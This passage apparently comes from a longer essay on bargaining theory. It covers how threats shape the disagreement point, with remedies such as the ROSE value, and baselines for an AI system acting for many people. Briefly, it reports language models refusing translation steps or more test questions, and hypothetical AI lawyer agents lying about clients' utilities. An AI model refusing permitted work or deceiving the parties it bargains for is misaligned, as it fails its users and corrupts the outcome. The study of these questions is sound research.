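Treutlein raises two objections to the threat point. It assumes that a party can commit to an action it would not want to carry out, which people often can't do. It also lets coercion shape the agreement, and Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. Threats seem even less relevant to his own subject, cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate.

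But he does not think the equilibrium solves the problem. In another of his examples, two parties pursue separate projects and get 5 each, and a third party, who happens to benefit from both projects, gets 15. If the two switched to a joint project, they would get 8 each and the third party only 5. With the equilibrium (5, 5, 15) as the baseline, the Nash solution is (6, 6, 17), so the first two parties would do better to ignore it and carry out the joint project.

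Treutlein suggests instead setting each party's baseline at the best it could get alone if the others formed whatever groups they liked and chose efficiently within them, but made no threats. In this example, the baseline becomes (5, 5, 5) and the Nash solution becomes (7, 7, 11). The first two parties still get less than the 8 each they could get by working together, so the designer would also need a floor for the pair.

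### The axiom that makes threats pay

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the reward for threats to the seemingly harmless axiom that losing actions never helps a party, or that gaining them never hurts. The post points out that the coco value gives everyone an incentive to invent worse ways to hurt the others, because having these options improves their own position even if they never use them. For example, if A gains an option that A doesn't care about and B would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, A can demand 500 dollars.

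Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car does have a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably expect its driver to swerve some of the time, so having the extra option makes that driver worse off.

The same happens with a jammer. Suppose A's jammer is stuck on and will block B whenever the two have no deal. The fallbacks are then 25 units for A and 0 for B, and B does well to accept 37.5 units. Now suppose the jammer has an off switch. If the talks failed, A would turn the jammer off, because it would then get 30 units instead of 25. The realistic fallbacks are therefore 30 for A and 10 for B, so A's share should fall from 62.5 to 60. The axiom rules this out, so A still gets at least 62.5 even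 though it would turn the jammer off if the talks failed.

A commenter on the post defends the threat point by arguing that an agent that chooses policies in advance, rather than one action at a time, would commit to jamming because it gains from the commitment. This argument assumes that B always adjusts to the threat. If B never concedes anything to threats, A's policy of jamming loses A 5 units whenever talks fail and gains it nothing.

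### Threats, vulnerability and spite

The Nash product depends only on the values in d, so the cause of B's low fallback doesn't affect the split. If a storm damaged both users' equipment and lowered the fallbacks from (30, 10) to (25, 0), the split would be 62.5/37.5, the same as when A threatens to jam B. A designer may reasonably object to one of these results and accept the other.

A deliberate threat is an action that a party would not take for its own sake if the talks failed. Jamming is such a threat because A would lose 5 units by doing it. Using an equilibrium as the baseline removes these threats, since in equilibrium each party does what is best for itself.

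An equilibrium disagreement point still reflects harm that a party causes in the ordinary pursuit of its own interests. In Leshem and Zehavi's example, the first transmitter interferes more with the second pair than the second does with the first, with interference factors of 0.7 and 0.4. If both factors were 0.4, the second pair's competitive rate would be 0.41 instead of 0.27, and the Nash solution would give that pair 1.14 instead of 1.08. The first pair gains from causing more interference, even though it makes no threats.

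The objective can favor a party that has done no harm if the other party is vulnerable. If B's equipment works badly without coordination and B's fallback is zero, A gets 65 units because B needs the deal more. Some people will regard this as unfair, while others will say that A has done nothing wrong and that B is better off with the deal than without it.

Spite is harder to handle, because a spiteful party values harming the other party for its own sake. Suppose A's utility is the units it receives minus 0.6 times the units B receives. If talks failed, A would now actually jam B, because A would gain 6 from B's loss of 10 units and lose only 5 by jamming. A's utility without a deal is 25. A deal that gives A x units is worth x − 0.6(100 − x) to A, which exceeds 25 only when x is above 53.1. B's fallback is zero, so the Nash solution splits the remaining 46.9 units equally and A gets 76.6.

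Spite thus earns A 16.6 units more than the original 60, although the baseline is an equilibrium and A's threat is sincere. A commenter on Diffractor's post notes that an equilibrium baseline gives agents a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, and this example shows how much they could gain. A designer can limit the effect by measuring utility in the units each user receives, but A's jamming would still give it 62.5 as long as the equilibrium includes it. (Fanatics, who would accept any loss for their cause, raise a related problem when an AI system acts for many people.)

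The line between extortion and fair trade also depends, as Treutlein remarks, on which outcome one treats as the default. Even when the payoffs are the same, withdrawing a relay station that A has always shared with B looks like a threat, while offering to share it for a price looks like trade if A has never shared it before.

### The trumpeter and the pianist

The moral objection is older than the networks. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, imagined a pianist, Luke, and a jazz trumpeter, Matthew, who live next door to each other and disturb each other when they play. Braithwaite wanted to advise them on how to divide their evenings fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the utilities on a convenient scale, with Luke's first:

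| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke is silent | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| Luke plays | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Luke's worst outcome is both of them playing, while Matthew's is neither of them playing. If they failed to agree and both played every evening, Matthew would therefore suffer less than Luke. The encyclopedia calls this Matthew's threat advantage.

Braithwaite's own solution does not use the Nash product. Suppes (1958) explains in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* that it builds on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa. The scheme measures one party's advantage over the other, so it needs a common unit of utility. Braithwaite set the unit by assuming that two particular changes help each man equally. In each change, one man switches from the strategy that best protects himself to the one that most limits his neighbor, while the neighbor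 keeps playing safe.

On the scale above, this means multiplying Matthew's utilities by 1.2. Each man then chooses the threat that is best for his relative advantage, and both choose to play. They then move to the efficient division at which their gains over that outcome are equal. Luke plays on 17 evenings out of every 43, and Matthew plays on the other 26. Suppes admired the project but doubted that the two men would be convinced by the geometrical argument for the unit.

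The Nash product needs no common unit, but it leaves Luke far worse off. If Luke plays alone on a fraction t of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest, Luke's utility is (1 + t)/2 and Matthew's is 1 − 7t/9. With "both play" as the disagreement point, the product is largest at t = 1/14, so Luke gets about 3 evenings out of 43.

| Rule | Disagreement point | Luke's share of the evenings |
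|---|---|---|
| Nash product | Both play | 7% |
| Nash product | Neither plays | 31% |
| Nash product | Security levels | 39% |
| Braithwaite's rule | Both play | 40% |

Playing over Luke's piano lowers Matthew's own utility from 2/9 to 1/9, but it ruins Luke's whole evening, so Matthew gains by threatening to do it. Matthew gets 13 of every 14 evenings largely because he minds the noise less.

The philosopher John Rawls rejected this way of dividing benefits. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes him as writing that the principle "To persons according to their threat advantage" is "not the basis of political justice". He argues that bargaining advantages build up over time through social history and accident, and should not shape the principles by which free and equal people agree to live. He measures gains from an equal division, which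 on the link is 50 units each.

Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so his remark does not automatically apply to two neighbors or a network. Many legitimate arrangements, including wage agreements and commercial contracts, reflect bargaining power. Anyone who thinks morality exists to benefit everyone also has to explain why it should cancel the differences in power that make some people harder to satisfy.

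The political philosopher Brian Barry criticized Braithwaite's solution and its rivals for distributing utility rather than opportunity. If the two men are sharing the evenings themselves, Luke's dislike of noise gives Matthew no claim to more of them. A simple version of this idea would give each man half the evenings, which leaves Luke with a utility of 0.75 and Matthew with 0.61. Both are much better off than when both play. But this view ignores how much the parties care, so it would give half the evenings to a man who hardly wanted to play.

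### Whether a deal has to reflect power to last

A defender of the threat point can reply that parties won't keep a deal that ignores real power. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* notes that parties are unlikely to accept an agreement unless they expect one another to keep it. Luke gains little from a fair division if Matthew ignores it and plays whenever he likes.

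The need for a stable deal cannot explain why Matthew should get 13 evenings out of 14, because neither man would gain by breaking any timetable on a given evening. On Luke's evenings, Matthew prefers staying silent to playing at the same time (2/9 against 1/9). On Matthew's evenings, Luke also prefers staying silent (1/2 against 0). This holds whether Luke has 3 or 40 of the 43 evenings.

On the link, A would break a deal that gave it less than the 30 units it can get on its own. That is a reason to guarantee A at least 30, but it does not justify the extra 2.5 units it gets as the jammer. If A refused a 60/40 deal and jammed B, it would get 25 units instead of 60.

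The reply is stronger when the parties bargain repeatedly. If jamming B once persuaded it to concede 2.5 units in every later round, A would recover its loss of 35 after 14 rounds. But B may refuse in order to protect its own reputation, since a user who gives in once can expect more threats.

Another defense is that the theory is meant to predict agreements, not to describe justice. If people do exploit their threats, a theory that ignored this would predict badly. Esteban and Sákovics go further in *Endogenous bargaining power*, arguing that the way a conflict would end should determine the whole agreement, not just the baseline.

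In Esteban and Sákovics's example, two siblings divide an inheritance of 10 euros. A legal fight would waste 7 euros and leave one sibling with 2 and the other with 1. Standard Nash bargaining splits the 7 euros equally, giving 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics point out that the siblings can first agree to take 2 and 1 and then dispute only the remaining 7. A fight over those 7 would again favor the stronger sibling by two to one, so they can agree to divide another part of the money in that ratio. Repeating this divides the whole inheritance two to one, giving 6.67 and 3.33.

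For the link, this rule rewards harm even more than the Nash product does. If a fight over any part of the capacity always favored A by three to one, as the fallbacks of 30 and 10 suggest, A would get 75 units. If A's jammer left B with nothing in every such fight, A would get all 100. The rule may predict well how some conflicts end, but few designers would want to use it to allocate capacity.

### When the operator controls the fallback

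The defense based on prediction applies only when the designer cannot control the outcome of disagreement. Suppose the operator decides what happens on the link when the users do not agree, and can block jamming. The fallbacks of 25 and 0 would then occur only if the operator allowed them. An operator who still enters them in the objective moves 2.5 units from B to A because of a threat that A cannot carry out. The need for a lasting deal does not justify this transfer either, because A cannot retaliate.

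The operator is responsible for B's weak position if B gets nothing without coordination only because the operator's default setting shuts B out. A default that gave both users 50 units would leave no surplus to bargain over. If B's fallback is low because B has poor equipment, the operator did not cause the weakness, but it still chooses whether to give B less because of it.

An operator can often prevent only some of the harm a party could do. For example, it can stop A from jamming the link but may be unable to stop A from canceling a contract with B elsewhere. A threat does not belong in the baseline if the operator could prevent it or if the party would not really carry it out. A credible threat that the operator cannot prevent may justify a concession to keep the system running, but the operator should record it as a concession rather than as part of a fair division.

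A program can introduce threats without anyone intending it. Suppose software agents simulate what the users would do without a deal, and the operator uses the result as d. If each agent maximizes the units its user would get in the simulation, A's agent won't jam, because jamming lowers A's total from 30 to 25. If each agent maximizes its user's final allocation, A's agent will learn to jam, because jamming raises that allocation from 60 to 62.5. The designer's choice of what the agents maximize therefore determines whether d is an equilibrium or a threat point.

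Measuring the fallback can lead A to carry out its threat. Suppose the operator sets the baselines from trials without the coordinator, which take up one hour in every hundred. If A jams B during a trial, A loses 5 units in that hour but gains 2.5 in each of the other 99, a gain of 247.5. B loses 10 units during the trial and 247.5 over the other 99 hours. An operator who can detect jamming should leave the jammed trials out of the average, because otherwise A has a reason to jam in every trial.

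## Ways to reduce the reward for threats

When nobody can block A's jammer, a designer can still keep the threat out of the disagreement point, choose a rule that depends less on that point, or change what the threat would damage.

### Gauthier's limit on starting positions

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people. Before they bargain, they have to respect a rule he calls the Lockean proviso, which says roughly that nobody may worsen another person's situation unless this is necessary to avoid worsening their own. He measures "worse" against what a person would have had if the two had never interacted. The bargain therefore doesn't start from the threat point, or from a state in which everyone preys on everyone else.

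Jamming breaks the rule, because A loses 5 units by doing it and doesn't need it to protect anything. The baseline therefore returns to (30, 10) and the split to 60/40. The proviso also helps with the shared relay station, where the default determined what counted as a threat and what counted as trade. If A stops sharing the relay, B usually ends up where it would have been without A, so A may ask for something in return for sharing it. But if B scrapped its own equipment because it relied on the relay, losing the relay leaves B worse off than if the two had never met, and A may not use that loss as leverage.

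The exception for self-protection allows a lot of harm. In Leshem and Zehavi's wireless example, the first pair could send at a rate of 3.33 alone, but only 1.53 when competing with the second pair. The first transmitter interferes with the second pair only as a by-product of defending its own rate, so the exception seems to cover that interference.

The proviso may also fail to pick a single baseline. Playing his trumpet over Luke's piano only makes Matthew worse off, so the proviso excludes evenings when both play. But it permits a baseline in which Luke plays every evening and another in which Matthew does. Both are efficient, so whichever one the designer picks becomes the final timetable.

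Critics raise three broader objections:

- **The motive.** Gauthier wants his morality to bind people who care only about themselves, and such a person has no obvious reason to give up a profitable threat before the bargaining starts. Gauthier answers that perceptive people will refuse to cooperate with anyone who is disposed to cheat. This works less well against someone who can hide the disposition.
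- **The imaginary bargain.** Nobody actually took part in the bargain. Gauthier replies that following its terms brings society closer to a voluntary association. But a person would have signed all sorts of absurd contracts in some imaginable situation, so he still has to explain why this imaginary contract binds anyone.
- **The unprotected.** The proviso constrains people only towards those they want to cooperate with. It gives no protection to someone who has nothing to offer.

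The first objection matters little to an operator, who can set the baseline even if A objects. The third objection still applies, because a Nash product protects only those the designer counts as parties.

### Correlated equilibrium as the fallback

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor proposes a baseline that each party would stick to if the talks failed. Any Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but Diffractor prefers a broader concept, the *correlated equilibrium*. A trusted device draws a combination of actions from a lottery and tells each party only its own action. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no party can gain on average by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the parties' actions are independent.

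A coin that decides each evening whether Luke or Matthew plays is a correlated equilibrium, since neither man gains by ignoring it. In the game where B can flood the link, B would never obey an instruction to flood, so the only correlated equilibrium is the ordinary equilibrium, (30, 10).

Diffractor gives practical reasons for using a correlated equilibrium as the baseline. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one, so the possible baselines form a convex set. Programs can also find a correlated equilibrium quickly, while finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard. Parties who can carry out a joint plan after a deal could probably also follow a shared signal without a deal.

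Diffractor also names two problems. First, there are usually many correlated equilibria and no principled way to choose among them. For Luke and Matthew, every timetable that gives each evening to one of them is a correlated equilibrium, so choosing one as the baseline effectively settles the whole dispute. Second, with three or more parties, Diffractor would divide the surplus according to what each group could achieve, but that depends on whether those outside the group act together or separately, and either case again has many equilibria.

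The objection that parties would change their preferences before bargaining applies here too. If A instructs its software agent to value jamming at slightly more than the 5 units lost by jamming, then jamming becomes the agent's best response when talks fail. The agent's fallback is then worth about 30 and B's is 0, so the split is 65/35. A gets more than the 62.5 it would have got from the bare threat, because the objective also compensates the agent for giving up jamming, which it now values. If the agent valued jamming at slightly less than 5, the split would be 60/40, so a tiny change in stated preferences can shift 5 units from B to A.

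The commenter who raised the objection did not think it was very strong, because the scheme gives no incentive for honest reports anyway. The commenter also suggested setting the baseline by what actually happens when bargaining fails. That would exclude bluffs, but A would again have a reason to jam, as it did in the trials without the coordinator.

### Rules that respond less to the baseline

A designer can also accept the threat point as the baseline and change the rule that uses it. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study this in a model where threats cost real resources:

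1. Two parties claim the same piece of land. Each also has its own labor, and can turn some of it into guns.
2. Whatever labor is left works the land to produce a good, which Anbarci and colleagues call butter. Each extra unit of land adds less butter than the one before.
3. If the parties fight, the winner takes all the disputed land, and a party with more guns is more likely to win. The expected result of a fight is the threat point.
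4. Both parties prefer a division to a fight, because of the diminishing returns. They divide the land by a rule they knew before they bought any guns.

"Guns" can also stand for legal fees or lobbying. Spending on them raises a party's threat payoff but shrinks the total available, so the choice of rule affects how much there is to share.

Anbarci and colleagues compare three rules. The *split-the-surplus* rule, also called the egalitarian solution, gives both parties equal gains. The *equal sacrifice* rule makes both parties give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs, where a party's ideal payoff is the most it could get while leaving the other its threat payoff. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lies between these two.

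Identical parties always divide the land equally, but they buy the most guns under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Both parties are therefore better off under equal sacrifice than under either of the other two rules. Buying guns benefits a party less under equal sacrifice because the threat point affects the division only through the ideal payoffs.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Two parties, A and B, dispute one unit of capacity, and each values a share at its square root. They spend g_A and g_B on weapons, measured in utility, and A wins a fight with probability p = g_A/(g_A + g_B). Before subtracting the spending, a fight is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so the disagreement point is (p, 1 − p). The utilities of the possible divisions form the quarter circle from earlier sections.

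Let r be the rate at which A's agreed utility rises with p when the parties are equal. An extra unit of spending raises p by 1/(4g) at that point, so A stops spending when r/(4g) = 1, which gives g = r/4. Under split-the-surplus, the condition x − p = y − (1 − p) gives r = 1. Under equal sacrifice, the ideal payoffs are √(1 − (1 − p)²) for A and √(1 − p²) for B, which gives r = 1/√3.

| Rule | Rate r | Each party's spending | Each party's final payoff |
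|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 1 | 0.250 | 0.457 |
| Nash product | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.514 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.761 | 0.190 | 0.517 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.577 | 0.144 | 0.563 |

Without weapons, each party would get 0.707. Weapons reduce this by 27 percent under the Nash product and by 20 percent under equal sacrifice. Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of their proofs because it is hard to compare algebraically, but in their simulations it behaved most like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as it does here.

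The remedy does nothing on a straight frontier, because all four rules then give the same split. On the link with fallbacks of 25 and 0, for example, the ideal payoffs are 100 and 75, and equal sacrifice gives 62.5/37.5, the same as the Nash product. Equal sacrifice also compares utility between people, which the Nash product avoids. In numerical work, Anbarci and colleagues found that the ranking of the rules can fail, leaving no rule that is best for both parties, but only when the parties differ substantially. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever best for both.

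A rule that ignored threats completely would not last in this model. If both parties expected an even split and bought no weapons, either could buy a tiny amount, win any fight for certain, and get a payoff of nearly 1 instead of 0.707.

### A status quo beside the threat point

The Nash product uses only one reference point, so a designer has to choose between the initial allocation, which is what the parties have, and the threat point, which reflects what they could do to each other. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, drop Nash's symmetry axiom and let the final allocation depend on both. This leads to a class of solutions instead of a simple formula like the Nash product. They still determine the direction in which a change in the threat point moves the final allocation, and they relate that effect to the effect of changing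 the initial allocation.

A simple rule in the same spirit, though not one of theirs, sets the baseline at a weighted average of the status quo and the threat point. On the link, the status quo is (30, 10) and the threat point is (25, 0), so a weight of 0.2 on the threat point gives a baseline of (29, 8) and a split of 60.5/39.5. A then gains 0.5 units from jamming instead of 2.5.

This protection can wear off if each agreement becomes the next status quo. With the same weight, A's lead over B starts at 20 units, and each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 25. After ten rounds A has 62.2 units, almost the 62.5 it would get from the threat point alone. Buoncristiani and colleagues prove a related result for their own model, in which repeated play brings the allocation ever closer to the Nash allocation under certain conditions. An operator can avoid the drift by keeping the original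 status quo in every round, but this also preserves any unfairness in it.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor went on to look for a value that would resist threats without a choice among equilibria. The result is the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction. Like the coco value, it assumes that the parties can pay each other in something they value equally. For two parties, it averages two imaginary negotiations. In one of them, A has the initiative:

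1. A commits to an action and assumes that B will respond with whatever is best for B.
2. A offers B just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead. A keeps that total minus what B could have got by itself.
3. A picks the action that makes this remainder largest. Call it S_A.
4. B then offers A the same S_A in return for joining the plan with the highest total of all, M. B keeps M − S_A.

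In the other negotiation, B has the initiative and can extract S_B. The average gives

A's value = M/2 + (S_A − S_B)/2

and B gets the rest of M.

In a version of the flooding game without the coordinated link, B can only send normally. A can take the shared link, for payoffs of (30, 10), or the private line, for (15, 25). M is 40, S_A is 40 − 10 = 30 and S_B is 40 − 30 = 10, so A's value is 30 and B's is 10. Now suppose A also has a jammer that lowers B's payoff by 10 whatever B does and leaves A's payoff unchanged. If A uses it, the total and what B could get by itself both fall by 10, so S_A is still 30. The ROSE value stays at (30, 10), while the coco value moves to (35, 5).

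Diffractor proves that the ROSE value ignores any such button, however much it destroys. The value also has these properties:

- The parties' values add up to the highest total they could achieve.
- No party gets less than its security level.
- Small changes in payoffs change the values only slightly, so there is no jump like the one from 60/40 to 65/35.

Diffractor shows that when one party can act freely and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only value that meets a short list of axioms, including resistance to threats.

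With more parties, the calculation ranks them in a random order and assigns each party the amount it adds to what the group ahead of it can secure. Each party's final value is its average over all orders. An earlier version split the parties into two teams at a time and could leave a party below its security level.

The resistance does not extend to *conditional* threats, which hurt the other party more if it responds in some ways than in others. Flooding is a conditional threat because it hurts A badly on the shared link but not at all on the private line. If B can flood and has the initiative, its best commitment is to flood half the time. A then gets 15 on either line, the highest total is 37.5, and S_B rises to 22.5. The ROSE value becomes 23.75 for A and 16.25 for B. B gains 6.25 units from flooding, compared with 12.5 under the coco value. If both parties developed many such threats,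 Diffractor expects the result to approach a coin toss over which party wins outright.

The ROSE value can also give little to people who help others, because no party gets more than the highest payoff it could reach without payments. A baker who has already baked a loaf, and can only give it away or throw it out, gets nothing for it, however much the customer wants it. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the baker would have to agree on a price before baking.

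In an ordinary bargaining problem, a ROSE point is an outcome on the frontier where both parties sacrifice equally from their ideal payoffs, using the frontier's slope at that outcome as the exchange rate between their utilities. The comparison therefore does not depend on the units of either party's utility. A curved frontier may have several ROSE points, so the designer needs a further rule to choose one.

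The threat point still affects the ROSE point in these problems, but once disagreement is bad enough that B would accept a zero share, making it worse for B gives A nothing more. Suppose that jamming would also wreck B's equipment, so the fallbacks are 25 for A and −50 for B. The Nash product then gives A 87.5 units. The ROSE point gives A 62.5, the same as when B's fallback was 0, because A could never demand more than the whole link.

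### Giving an agent a surrogate goal

The remedies so far try to make threats less profitable. A *surrogate goal* instead leaves them equally profitable and reduces the damage when someone carries one out. The owner of an AI agent gives it an extra goal that the owner does not care about, so that others can threaten that goal instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business whose rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the business leaves the local market. The owner tells the agent to treat the rival burning $100 as equally bad. The rival can then threaten to burn the money, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the business loses nothing.

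On the link, B could make its agent consider it as bad for A to waste 5 units of its own capacity as for B to lose 10 units to jamming. A then threatens to waste 5 units instead of jamming, the fallbacks in the agents' utilities are still 25 and 0, and the split is still 62.5/37.5. But if talks fail, B keeps its 10 units. With a failure rate of 10 percent, B's average rises from 33.75 to 34.75 units, and A's doesn't change.

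A surrogate goal works only if the operator counts it. If the operator measures utility in units received, the fallbacks are 25 and 10 and A gets only 57.5, so A will go back to threatening to jam. An operator that refuses to count spite or invented preferences therefore also prevents surrogate goals from working.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal without changing in other ways. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each contained an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They asked each model 20 times per scenario whether it would give in. The aim was for the model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one. They compared four methods:

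- a prompt that explains the surrogate goal
- fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and answers the translation, each in a separate conversation
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation step

Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, the three-step procedure was nearly as good, and the plain prompt was much worse. The fine-tuned models were trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. They did better when trained on their own earlier answers than on answers from a stronger model.

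The three-step procedure had the smallest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, and checked whether each method changed the models' chance of acting to save it. That chance changed by about 1 to 5 percentage points under the three-step procedure, slightly over 5 with the plain prompt, and about 9 with fine-tuning. With the plain prompt, it changed by more than 10 points when models had to answer without reasoning first. The plain prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests, apparently because the model refused more questions.

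These results show that a model can respond to the two kinds of threat alike, but not that anyone would redirect a threat, because no experiment included a threatener who could choose. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and needed coaching before the test made sense. Some never gave in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as real ones. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The agents could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer negative advertisements with its own campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent answer to burned money would be.

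If an agent minds threats against its surrogate goal as much as ordinary threats, the threatener is indifferent between them. The owner can make the threatener prefer to target the surrogate goal by making the agent less likely to give in to ordinary threats. That raises the risk of real harm if the threatener doesn't know about the surrogate goal or doesn't believe the agent has it.

### Who has to cooperate

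An operator that divides the link can impose any of the first four remedies below if it knows the parties' payoffs. Two agents who bargain directly need each other's cooperation to adopt them.

| Remedy | Who has to cooperate when there is no operator | If the threatener refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's proviso or an equilibrium baseline | Both parties, who have to agree on which fallbacks count | The bargain starts from the threat point |
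| A less sensitive rule | Both parties, before either invests in threats | Both invest as before |
| A status quo beside the threat point | Both parties, who have to agree on the status quo and its weight | The threat point counts in full |
| The ROSE value | Both parties, who have to reveal their options and be able to pay each other | The threat earns what it did before |
| A surrogate goal | The target adopts it, and the threatener has to believe in it | The threatener aims at the original target |

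The first four remedies take something away from the threatener, so it has a reason to refuse them. It has no such reason to refuse a surrogate goal, which takes nothing from it. A target could also act alone by committing its agent never to give in. If the threatener believes the commitment, it gains nothing from the threat, but if it doesn't, the target suffers the full harm.

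## Baselines for an AI system that acts for many people

If an AI system became powerful enough to shape how everyone lives, its builders could have it bargain on everyone's behalf instead of imposing their own values. The disagreement point would then be what happens to humanity without a bargain. Writers on AI have proposed three main candidates: everyone dies, one person chosen at random decides everything, or nobody builds the AI.

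Different baselines can lead to very different futures. Suppose an AI has to choose for ten people and may choose a lottery over three futures: a good one, one in which nine of the people suffer mild harm, and one in which those nine suffer severe harm. The nine value these futures at 1, −10 and −1,000. The tenth is a fanatic who thinks the others deserve punishment and values them at 0, 0.5 and 1.

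| Baseline | Value to each of the nine | Value to the fanatic | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, worth 0 to everyone | 0 | 0 | Good future, with a 1 in 110 chance of mild harm |
| Random dictator | −99.1 | 0.1 | Mild harm for certain |
| Each person's worst case | −1,000 | 0 | Mild harm for certain |
| Everyone dying, if the fanatic wants to live | −100 | −1 | Good future for certain |
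| Everyone dying, if the fanatic doesn't mind | −100 | 0 | Mild harm with a probability of 92% |
| No AI, if the fanatic prefers that to the good future | 0 | 0.2 | No agreement |

In the first row, if mild harm has probability m and the good future has probability 1 − m, each of the nine gains 1 − 11m and the fanatic gains 0.5m. The sum of the logs, 9 log(1 − 11m) + log(0.5m), is largest at m = 1/110, where the nine gain 0.9 each. The fanatic has to gain something, because a gain of zero would make the whole product zero. If one person in N is a fanatic, the others lose only 1/N of what they could have gained.

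### Everyone dying

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a bargain among all the people alive when the AI starts running, with everyone dying as the disagreement point. She expects that if nobody builds an AI that pursues human values, somebody will build one that doesn't, and it will kill everyone. With this disagreement point, the bargain leaves nobody with an outcome they consider worse than dying. Kosoy also wants a rule that most people and the most powerful groups would accept without starting a war or an AI race to get something better. Future generations are not parties to the bargain, but they can count through the utilities of living people who care about them.

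This baseline favors whoever minds dying least, as the two death rows in the table show. It also does little to protect people whom many others hate, which worried Kosoy. Suppose a notorious person values a decent life at 1 and a miserable one, barely better than death, at 0.01. A million other people value their own lives at 1 and would each gain an extra 0.0001 from that person's misery. Their gains would multiply the Nash product by about 10⁴³, while the person's loss would only divide it by 100, so the Nash solution gives the person a miserable life with certainty. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Kosoy thought looked better here, would give the miserable life a probability of only about 1 in 10,000.

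Kosoy later proposed a repair with two rounds of bargaining:

1. Alter each person's utility function so that it rates every outcome as if everyone else's experiences were whatever that person would like best. The person's own experiences, and facts that nobody experiences, stay as they are.
2. Bargain over the altered utilities, with everyone dying as the baseline.
3. Calculate how good the result is for each person by their original, unaltered utility. These numbers are the new baseline.
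4. Bargain again from this baseline with the original utilities.

In the first round, the million haters already count as having their extra 0.0001, so they gain nothing by making the notorious person miserable. That person enters the second round with a decent life and can refuse anything worse. Deals that benefit both sides remain possible. For example, if Alice's and Bob's private worlds each contain something that disgusts the other but hardly matters to its owner, the second round removes both.

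The repair depends on telling one person's experiences from another's. A critic pointed out that someone might want to experience, in full detail, a simulation of an enemy suffering. If the simulation counts as that person's own experience, the first round allows it and the second round starts from that outcome. If the simulated enemy counts as a separate person, the suffering in the first round is imaginary, and the enemy actually gets what the enemy wants. Kosoy agreed that a rigorous answer needs a theory that nobody has finished, though she was cautiously optimistic that one exists.

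Some people may also prefer everyone dying to any future that contains people, for example because they think nothing can justify suffering. A single such person leaves no outcome that everyone prefers to the baseline. Kosoy considered excluding extreme outliers, or altering their utilities further to ignore facts that nobody experiences. Either way, somebody has to decide who counts as an outlier, and a careless rule could also catch altruists who reasonably fear a future with enormous suffering.

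People would also have a reason to lie about their utilities. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer that makes the best possible case for its client, so that nobody loses out by being a poor negotiator. Wei Dai objected that the lawyers would have the same reason to lie as their clients. A lawyer can call a tolerable outcome worse than death, which removes it from the feasible set and may bring the client something better. But the lawyers could together remove every outcome. Each lawyer bears only part of that harm, so Dai concluded that the probability of everyone dying has to be above zero.

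A small model shows how strong the temptation to exaggerate can be. Two people divide 100 units, and for each of them getting nothing is as bad as dying. B's lawyer will claim that anything below some level is worse than dying for B, and A's lawyer thinks every level from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A's lawyer then does best by claiming a level of 33.3 for A, even though the true level is 0, and this leads to no deal a third of the time.

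Dai added that failure might not kill everyone, and that lawyers who knew this would lie more. If A would in fact keep 20 units after a failure, the best claim rises to 46.7, and talks fail 47 percent of the time. This is a serious problem for the baseline, because an AI that cares about people has no good reason to let everyone die when the bargain it is running fails, and the lawyers can work that out. Kosoy accepted that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution. Her other ideas included learning people's values from records made before the AI gave anyone a reason to lie.

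### One person drawn by lot

The random dictator baseline comes from a plan for a superintelligent AI described in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what people now living would want the AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then agree.

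People might still disagree. In the parliamentary version, which borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea for moral theories, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. They must negotiate as if one vote drawn at random would decide everything, although the AI doesn't draw one. A delegate who refuses to compromise therefore expects the random dictator point. This imagined lottery gives minorities some leverage. Arbital's example is that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since few other people would gain much from it.

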